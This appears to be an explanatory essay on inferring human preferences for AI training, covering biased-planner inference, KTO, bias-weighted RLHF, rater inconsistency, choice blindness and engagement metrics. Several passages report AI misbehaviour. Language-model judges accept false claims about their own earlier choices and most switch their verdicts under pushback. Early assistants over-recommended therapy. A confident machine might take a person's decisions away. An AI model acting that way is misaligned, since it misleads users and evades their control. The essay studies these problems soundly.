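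Studying the brain directly would add evidence that behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a hand that will probably win, although her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. She may instead want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chance from his manner and calls if it is below half. Anyone who could read the procedure in her brain could tell which explanation was right, provided they knew which quantity stood for her chance of winning. The quantities in a brain aren't labelled, so a neuroscientist would have to interpret them too.

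### Writing the biases in

One way to supply the missing assumption is to write it into the program, as Evans and colleagues did with the hyperbolic discounting described earlier. Their program models two types of impatient people. A "naive" person takes the shorter route past the doughnut shop without foreseeing that they will give in to temptation, while a "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route. The program uses Bayes's rule to find which combinations of type, values, beliefs, impatience and random error best explain a person's trips.

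In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and took a detour to the vegetarian café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, because the detour made sense as a way to avoid temptation. A version that did not model the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as an accident.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café, and then rated temptation as the best explanation for both a lapse and a detour. Without that evidence, people more often explained the same walks by ordinary preferences or mistaken beliefs.

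These experiments use onlookers' judgements as the standard, so the program inherits whatever normative assumptions the onlookers share. Evans and colleagues call for an alternative standard. Their discounting formula contains another such assumption, because it treats the undiscounted value as the real one. The formula accurately describes the dieter's preferences both at home and at the shop, but the designers decided that her preference at home was what she really valued.

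### Learning the biases from data

A program that assumes people have a particular bias can misjudge what they value if the assumption is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

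Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grid worlds. One kind planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, tempted by nearby rewards or prone to random error, and some combined random error with another bias. They used a neural network as the planner and adjusted both it and the inferred rewards to fit 8,000 examples of behaviour. They then planned with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward these plans achieved.

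Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to make some assumptions. In both versions of their method, they assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples. In the other, they also assumed that people are close to rational, and built in this assumption by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

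On average, the version with some known rewards achieved 89% of the best possible reward, and the version that started from a perfect planner achieved 86%. The same network achieved 67% when trained to assume that people were perfectly rational, and 80% when trained to assume that they followed the Boltzmann rule.

The researchers also tried starting from an untrained network, with no assumption that people are close to rational. This version achieved only 3% of the possible reward, although it predicted behaviour better. For the person who planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72% of moves in new grid worlds, against 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. It had found a planner and a reward that together fitted the behaviour, but the reward was close to useless.

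Learning the planner also has a drawback, because a neural network plans less accurately than an exact calculation. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. But the exact planner fell to 9% when the same person made random errors, and it averaged 72% over all 12 kinds of people. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learned biases and known ones. All of their people were simulated. The assumption that someone plans the same way across tasks may not hold for real people, who often have rules of thumb for particular tasks.

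### When mistakes are informative

It seems natural that a perfectly rational person would be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often untrue. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfect planner values a situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)).

In words, the value of a situation is the most a person can expect from any one action, adding the immediate reward *r* to the value of the next situation *s*′, discounted by γ. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with the choice rule adds random error, inflating the probabilities *P* of good outcomes produces optimism, and lowering γ produces short-sightedness.

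The researchers simulated people with each bias in small random worlds and gave a program the correct model of the bias. At some strength, every bias but one let the program learn more about the person's values than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a simplified version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

Under the choice rule, errors can help an observer infer how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose a person values A more than B, by either 1 or 3. A perfectly rational person picks A every time in both cases, so an observer can't learn the size of the gap from their choices. With β = 1, a person who makes errors picks A about 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which gap is correct.

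Short-sightedness can similarly help show what people value. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all of them, so the program learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough. On average, watching this driver gave the program as much information as narrowing the four rewards down to two.

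These benefits depend on having the right model of the bias. When the program assumed that people with systematic biases were making random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. However, programs that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still tended to do much better than programs that assumed random error. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that small errors in the model are often tolerable. But Chan and colleagues also used simulated people, each with a single known bias, whereas real people have several biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

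### Prospect theory as a training objective

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected. In a version from 1992, the value of a change *x* for a typical participant was

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss.

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Losing $100 feels more than twice as bad as gaining $100 feels good, so this person would refuse a coin toss to win or lose $100. The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, so a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%.

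In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues used the shape of this value function in Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), the method mentioned earlier that learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels instead of pairs. Like direct preference optimization (DPO), it scores each answer by how much more likely the training has made it:

*r* = log(probability of the answer now / probability before KTO training).

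*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each answer it is

λ_D × (1 − logistic(β(*r* − *z*₀))) if the answer is good, and

λ_U × (1 − logistic(β(*z*₀ − *r*))) if it is bad.

Training minimises the average over all the answers. Here *z*₀ is the reference point, the λs set how much good and bad answers count, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

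KTO keeps the reference point and the idea that each further step away from it matters less. With β and λ_D at 1, a good answer whose *r* equals *z*₀ has a loss of 0.5. Raising *r* by 2 cuts the loss by 0.38, to 0.12, but raising *r* by another 2 cuts it by only 0.10, to 0.02.

KTO also leaves out prospect theory's decision weights and changes the meaning of its reference point. In prospect theory, the reference point describes a person's situation or expectations, while *z*₀ describes the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines *z*₀ as the expected divergence between the model's current and original behaviour, and *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) estimates it from each small batch of training examples. Loss aversion is optional. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, both λs are 1 by default,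 so a thumbs-down counts no more than a thumbs-up unless a developer changes them. *SLIME* (2026) notes that developers can also adjust the λs when they have far more bad examples than good ones. The values then reflect the make-up of the data rather than how people feel about losses.

The logistic curve also flattens much more than the 1992 formula does. If a good answer's *r* is far below *z*₀, the curve is almost flat, so the answer has little effect on training. This helps if someone marked the answer as good by mistake, but hurts if the answer is what the model needed to learn.

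KTO works well in practice. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls it widely used, and *SLIME* reports that it matches or exceeds methods such as DPO. This doesn't show that the psychology is right, because KTO's performance could also come from its ability to use cheaper and more plentiful data. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) credits it with human-like asymmetries but criticises it for relying on strong assumptions.

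Unlike the other repairs, KTO builds the curve into the training objective. Evans and colleagues modeled a bias to infer what people valued from what they did. With KTO, if a developer turns loss aversion on, the model learns to satisfy loss-averse people instead of correcting for their loss aversion.

### Giving less weight to suspect judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, treat biases as errors to remove. They keep the choice rule but give every comparison its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and then

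β = logistic(*k* × (θ − *D*)),

where θ is the threshold and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.4. A comparison with *D* = 0.2 therefore gets a β of 0.998, while one with *D* = 0.6 gets 0.002 and has almost no effect on the reward model. With these settings, the formula works much like a switch that turns suspect comparisons off.

The judge assesses both the question and the answer the rater chose. One of the paper's examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a woman with a history of political activism. Most then think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake provides especially useful evidence, so the method gives that answer full weight. In a smaller experiment, a version that considered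 only the question did no better than ordinary training.

For the main test, Horter and colleagues took a collection of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases and turned each into a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one. They simulated human raters by labelling the biased answer as better three times as often as the unbiased one. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and tested the trained model on 2,900 new questions.

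| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed or random β | about 2% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

A fixed β fails at any value because it shrinks every comparison equally, so the biased labels still outweigh the unbiased ones. The method also helped with other mixtures of labels. With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the model gave unbiased answers 83% of the time, compared with 48% for a fixed β. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the method's figure was 54%. Another language model, Qwen3, improved from 46% without training to 60% with the method. Mistral's score on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

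The pattern was similar in a smaller collection of 205 questions, with 49% unbiased answers compared with about 10% for a fixed β. The model also beat its untrained version by 8 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

How much the method helps depends almost entirely on the judge's accuracy. In the main test, the judge picked out the biased answer in 82% of pairs. For the 21 biases where its accuracy was above 85%, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores and found that the adjusted βs still helped more than they hurt on average, even when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But for this test they only recalculated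 the βs and did not retrain the model.

The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. They chose *k* and θ using questions with known answers. Because three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, what the model learned depended mostly on the judge. Training a model directly on the judge's preferences would have shown how much the raters' labels added, but the researchers compared the method only with fixed and random βs and with untrained models.

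Horter and colleagues worry about paternalism. They ask what it means to recover a true preference that differs from the one a person expressed, and they accept that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback is risky. They respond that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people may trust a chatbot's answers without much question, so a bias passed on to it could in turn affect its users.

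This defence is strongest where an independent standard exists, as probability theory does for the Linda problem. It is weaker for matters of taste or caution. Horter and colleagues list people's greater sensitivity to losses among the distortions that can affect ratings, while KTO allows developers to build the same sensitivity into the goal. Experiments on loss aversion cannot show which approach is right. A rater who prefers the more cautious of two answers because they hate losing money has broken no rule of logic, and a judge that marks the choice as biased has replaced the rater's values with its own. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an extreme form of this danger, in which a machine that is confident about what an imperfect person values can better satisfy its own estimate of those values by taking the person's decisions away.

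## Preference ratings as psychological measurements

Methods that give less weight to suspect judgements assume that the rater has a preference and that a bias has distorted it. But some ratings may not reflect any preference. When a paid rater has to pick the better of two answers, the record looks the same whether they had a firm view, formed one on the spot or clicked at random.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions that RLHF makes about raters' choices: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' answers removes the remaining error. The paper concentrates on the first two because other researchers have already questioned the third.

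Averaging across raters removes some errors but not others. Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and that 30% of all raters click at random. A's share falls to 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 66%. Random clicking narrows the gap but can't put B ahead. Now suppose that the 30% always pick whichever answer comes first, and that B always comes first. A's share falls to 51%, and with a few more such raters B would win, however many people the developer hired. Shuffling the order fixes this problem, but it doesn't remove any bias caused by the question or the instructions, which are the same for every rater.

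### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied these problems since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no stable opinion and to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

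When a preference is constructed, the person does weigh real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the question. For example, people sometimes choose A over B but then score B higher when rating each separately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers can still be useful. Someone who picks A in three settings out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer could reasonably train on it. The danger is that the choice depends on something a model should not learn, such as the wording.

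Raters can also have firm preferences but interpret the question differently. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. "Which answer is more helpful?" may lack this property, because one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the problem.

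Which answer is rated better can depend heavily on the criterion. *Helpful or Safe?* describes a test on 500 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference collection. Two general-purpose reward models matched the collection's labels on 73% and 75% of the pairs, but a model that scored safety matched them on only 45%. Developers ran into the same conflict early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because training had put too much weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness.

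Pairwise choices alone often can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are choosing at random. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone tossed a coin. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify the different types of rater in a group, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

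Many ratings are probably still sound. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for a sound rating: raters agree on what they are judging, they already have stable views about it, and the task records those views without distorting them. Choosing between a correct answer and an obviously bad one plausibly meets all three. However, developers rely on preferences most where no answer is correct. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book gives the examples of judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder.

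### Testing raters for consistency

If a rater has a real preference, changes that don't matter shouldn't affect it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four tests of this, in which a rater judges the same item twice, judges two wordings of the same request, compares two answers shown in both orders, or judges several items that involve the same value.

The researchers applied the first two tests to two existing datasets. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Both use scales that run up to 100, and the researchers counted ratings of similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater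 on 37%.

The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers matched items by prompt similarity, and about half of the 136 inconsistencies they examined involved different replies, which may have deserved different scores. Only 44 cases involved a person giving different scores to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these 44 into four kinds of response.

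| Kind of response | Share of the 44 cases | One rater's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 57% | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 32% | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 9% | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
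| Genuine but unsettled preference | 2% | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a user's political statement | Use for training |

The greeting is a good example of a case where scores don't reflect anyone's values. But the shares depend on the researchers' judgement of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain them. They also looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the table doesn't show how common non-attitudes are overall. Scores out of 100 may also vary more than choices between two answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing is sometimes easier.

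In the PluriHarms data, raters scored three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent despite their different wording. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

These results also show that averaging removes the effect of wording only when individual reactions to it cancel out. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two requests scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. In the reactor pair, 24% did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and only the first reactor request mentioned increasing the reaction rapidly, which could reasonably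 sound worse.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the verdict of a group. Few PluriHarms raters saw near-identical requests often enough to answer this, so the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores.

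A value near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters had values below 1. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer could not use them to screen raters for consistency in advance.

The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average. To imitate projects with few raters, the researchers repeatedly drew five people for each request and took the majority view on whether it was harmful. They report that leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

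This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were noise. Suppose a rater scores five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are innocent and others are dangerous. If that rater's scores across all requests vary about as much, the measure counts the rater as no better than random. A rater who scores all five between 80 and 90 because they concern privacy looks very consistent. Excluding the first kind of rater may remove people who judge each request on its details and who hold more permissive values.

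Some of the reversals probably also came from borderline requests, where any change of raters can reverse the majority in a group of five. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues list 17 reversals when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The experiment still shows that the choice of raters can change what a system learns to treat as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

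### Choices swapped in secret

Further evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly gave them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Later studies found the same effect with moral and political opinions, although people noticed more of those switches.

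In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped in the kind of task that RLHF raters do. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, they saw the answer they had selected alone on a new page and were asked to explain why it was better. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

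One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that said people had associated the planet Venus with the Devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Wu concludes that the preferences RLHF uses are partly products of how developers ask for them. That may be true, but the swaps are weak evidence for it. Each one happened after the participant had chosen, when an ordinary project would already have recorded the correct label. Failing to notice a swap shows that the participant either didn't remember a stranger's text well or trusted the page, which displayed only one answer. It doesn't show that they lacked a good reason for their original choice or would have chosen differently if asked again.

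The participants' explanations point the same way. Language models classified them, and Wu reports checking the results by hand.

| Participant's explanation after a swap | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

More people described their original choice than the substitute, which suggests that many remembered something of what they had liked. Wu argues that a rater who notices a swap but says nothing still produces a corrupted label. This would be true only if the swap came before the system recorded the choice.

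Other studies support Wu's conclusion better. In some, people who came to believe they had chosen a particular face preferred it in later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. Those results show that a false belief about a past choice can change a later one. Measuring how stable ratings are in normal conditions would require giving people the same pairs again without deception, which Wu lists as future work.

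### Model judges and corrupted labels

Wu also ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

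Four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim when they had stated only their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, from 1.5% to 52%. Wu takes this as a sign that some models were only matching the claim against their earlier text, although six models objected almost every time with or without reasons.

The models were much worse at resisting open disagreement. In a separate test, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time. This is a serious weakness in a judge that has to defend its verdict. It matters less when a program records the first answer and ends the conversation, as is usual when models label training data.

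In the last experiment, Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in some of them. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. Yet the small model's accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it ranked the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

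The choice rule explains most of this. If people prefer A 73% of the time and someone swaps 30% of the labels, A still wins 59% of the comparisons (0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%). The inferred gap in value falls from 1 to about 0.37, but A stays ahead. As with a wrong β, shrinking every gap equally changes no rankings, so a halved gap doesn't by itself mean the reward model is half as good.

The wrong labels also did damage that hardly showed in accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked the answers differently from its uncorrupted version in 11% of pairs, and with 30% swapped, in 20%. Its scores also became more closely tied to answer length. The errors did more harm on close calls, where one would expect raters to be least certain. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the ranking in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest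 gaps were swapped.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each question. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, because such labels contain no information. The scores it gave to its own picks still rose as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the method was working.

These results show what would happen if a given share of labels were wrong, but not how many are wrong in practice. The 91% figure does not provide this error rate, because it measures how often people overlook a swap rather than how often they choose wrongly.

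### Borrowing from survey design

The simplest remedy is to ask raters some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. For a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

The choice rule itself predicts some inconsistency. A rater who picks A with probability *p* each time gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For the rater who prefers A 73% of the time, this probability is 61%, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. With 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish the two raters. The test works better on pairs with a clear difference. If *p* is 95%, the rater should give the same answer twice about 91% of the time, and someone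 who falls well short of that is probably not paying attention.

Raters should also be able to say that they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option with no penalty, and suggest treating frequent use of it as a sign of a bad question. It helps to distinguish "these are equally good" from "I can't tell". The first is a judgement that a reward model can learn from, by counting it as half a vote for each answer. The second contains no judgement and is better left out.

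Differences in how raters interpret a question require other methods. Developers can replace "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, or interview raters about what they took the question to mean. They can also check whether groups of raters respond differently to particular items. A full set of these tests would add at least 50% to the cost of collecting ratings, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it mainly for research and for datasets that many people will use.

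D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is already a kind of survey but falls short of survey research standards, such as defining which population the answers represent and checking that a question measures what it is meant to measure. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because companies tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements. The result partly reflects the company's rules, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process.

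### Training raters to fit the formula

Most remedies try to make the data or the model reflect people more accurately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people choose so that their choices fit the model. They used a delivery game like the one in Knox and colleagues' earlier experiment and tried to make people compare routes either by summed reward or by regret.

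Researchers tried three ways to move people's choices between routes towards a particular measure, either summed reward or regret. Displaying the measure for each route moved choices towards it, and programs then usually learned better rewards from those choices. This was only a proof of concept, because the display depends on the true reward, which nobody knows in a real project. Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked, with ten people in each group. Changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some cases.

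Training did not always carry over to a new task. When people trained on the delivery game moved to one about a spaceship, those taught to use summed reward still used it more than an untrained group did. Those taught to use regret did not use it more than an untrained group, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and they were tired.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences but not the underlying reward. This claim is reasonable in their game, where they told every player what each outcome was worth. Training can help a player work out which route is better by those values without changing the values themselves.

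Even there, a better fit did not always mean a better measurement. Training people to use regret helped programs learn good driving from their choices. Training them to use summed reward made their choices fit that model more closely, but programs learned comparatively poor driving from them. The experiment also shows how easily ratings can change. Both groups knew the same rewards, but their training affected which routes they said they preferred.

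With chatbot answers, nobody can supply the true values in advance. Whether training raters is then legitimate depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters as an extension of the designers, as a source of evidence and as an authority. If raters are applying the designers' standards, training them makes sense, as it does for exam markers. If their choices are supposed to be evidence of what people want, teaching them a rule for choosing replaces part of that evidence with the rule. Raters may do something similar without training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

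Training can make raters agree with the formula without improving the measurement, so agreement alone can't show that the measurement has improved. A better test would check how well raters' choices predict a decision they make outside the rating task, such as which of two assistants they keep after using both for a month. If trained raters' choices predict this decision better than untrained raters' choices do, the training has helped them report what they value.

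## Reading wants from clicks and emotions from faces

Paid raters know that someone wants their opinion, but much more of the data about what people want comes from people who are doing something else, such as scrolling through videos. A recommender system, which picks and orders posts, videos or products for each user, treats clicks and watch time as evidence of what that user wants. Emotion recognition software similarly infers what people feel from their faces or voices.

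### Engagement as a measure of wants

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. Most recommender systems rely on revealed preferences. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*).

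Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study what happens when a platform aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, it would be safer to assume the guest wanted more.

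The user in their model has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability *p*, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking system 1's habits into account.

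Each item is worth *v* to system 2 on average and takes up time worth *W*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that system 2 is still interested. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. System 2 therefore stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which wastes *W*. Adding the two parts together gives

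session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

considered benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The user stays away if the benefit would be negative. Suppose *q* is 0.9, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and the platform gradually raises *p* by making its content more moreish.

| *p* | Average items per session | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
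| 0.91 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The platform sees sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero benefit.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. If *p* stays at 0 and the platform holds system 2's interest for longer, by raising *q* to about 0.93, sessions also reach 14 items, but the benefit rises to 14. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this case from the one in which the benefit fell to 6. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If *v* in the example were 2 + *p*, the benefit would climb from 10 to nearly 15 as *p* rose to about 0.7, and then fall.

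The model shows how engagement could mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often it does. It also depends on the normative assumption that the reflective system's preferences are the ones that matter.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

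The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a random tweet from Twitter's ranking would be angrier than a random recent tweet about 63% of the time.

| Measure | Twitter's ranking compared with the latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
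| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets than when it showed the latest ones first. But users said they liked the ranked tweets only slightly more than the latest ones overall, and that they liked the ranking's political choices less. Because both sets of tweets were available for comparison, the accounts people had chosen to follow can't fully explain the difference.

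The researchers then simulated a third ranking from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

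These results come from one site at one time, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third ranking also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from their political opponents if there had been any.

### Haste in the training data

People make some choices more carefully than others, and a system trained on hasty ones may learn prejudices that people would reject on reflection. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, model this by changing the choice rule. A person clicks on a post worth *u* to them with probability logistic(*u*) if someone from their own group wrote it, and logistic(*u*(1 − *b*)) if an outsider did. The bias *b* is larger when people choose quickly. If *b* is 0.4 and an outsider's post is worth 1, the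 person clicks on it 65% of the time instead of 73%, and a system that infers value from clicks will estimate the post's value as only 0.6.

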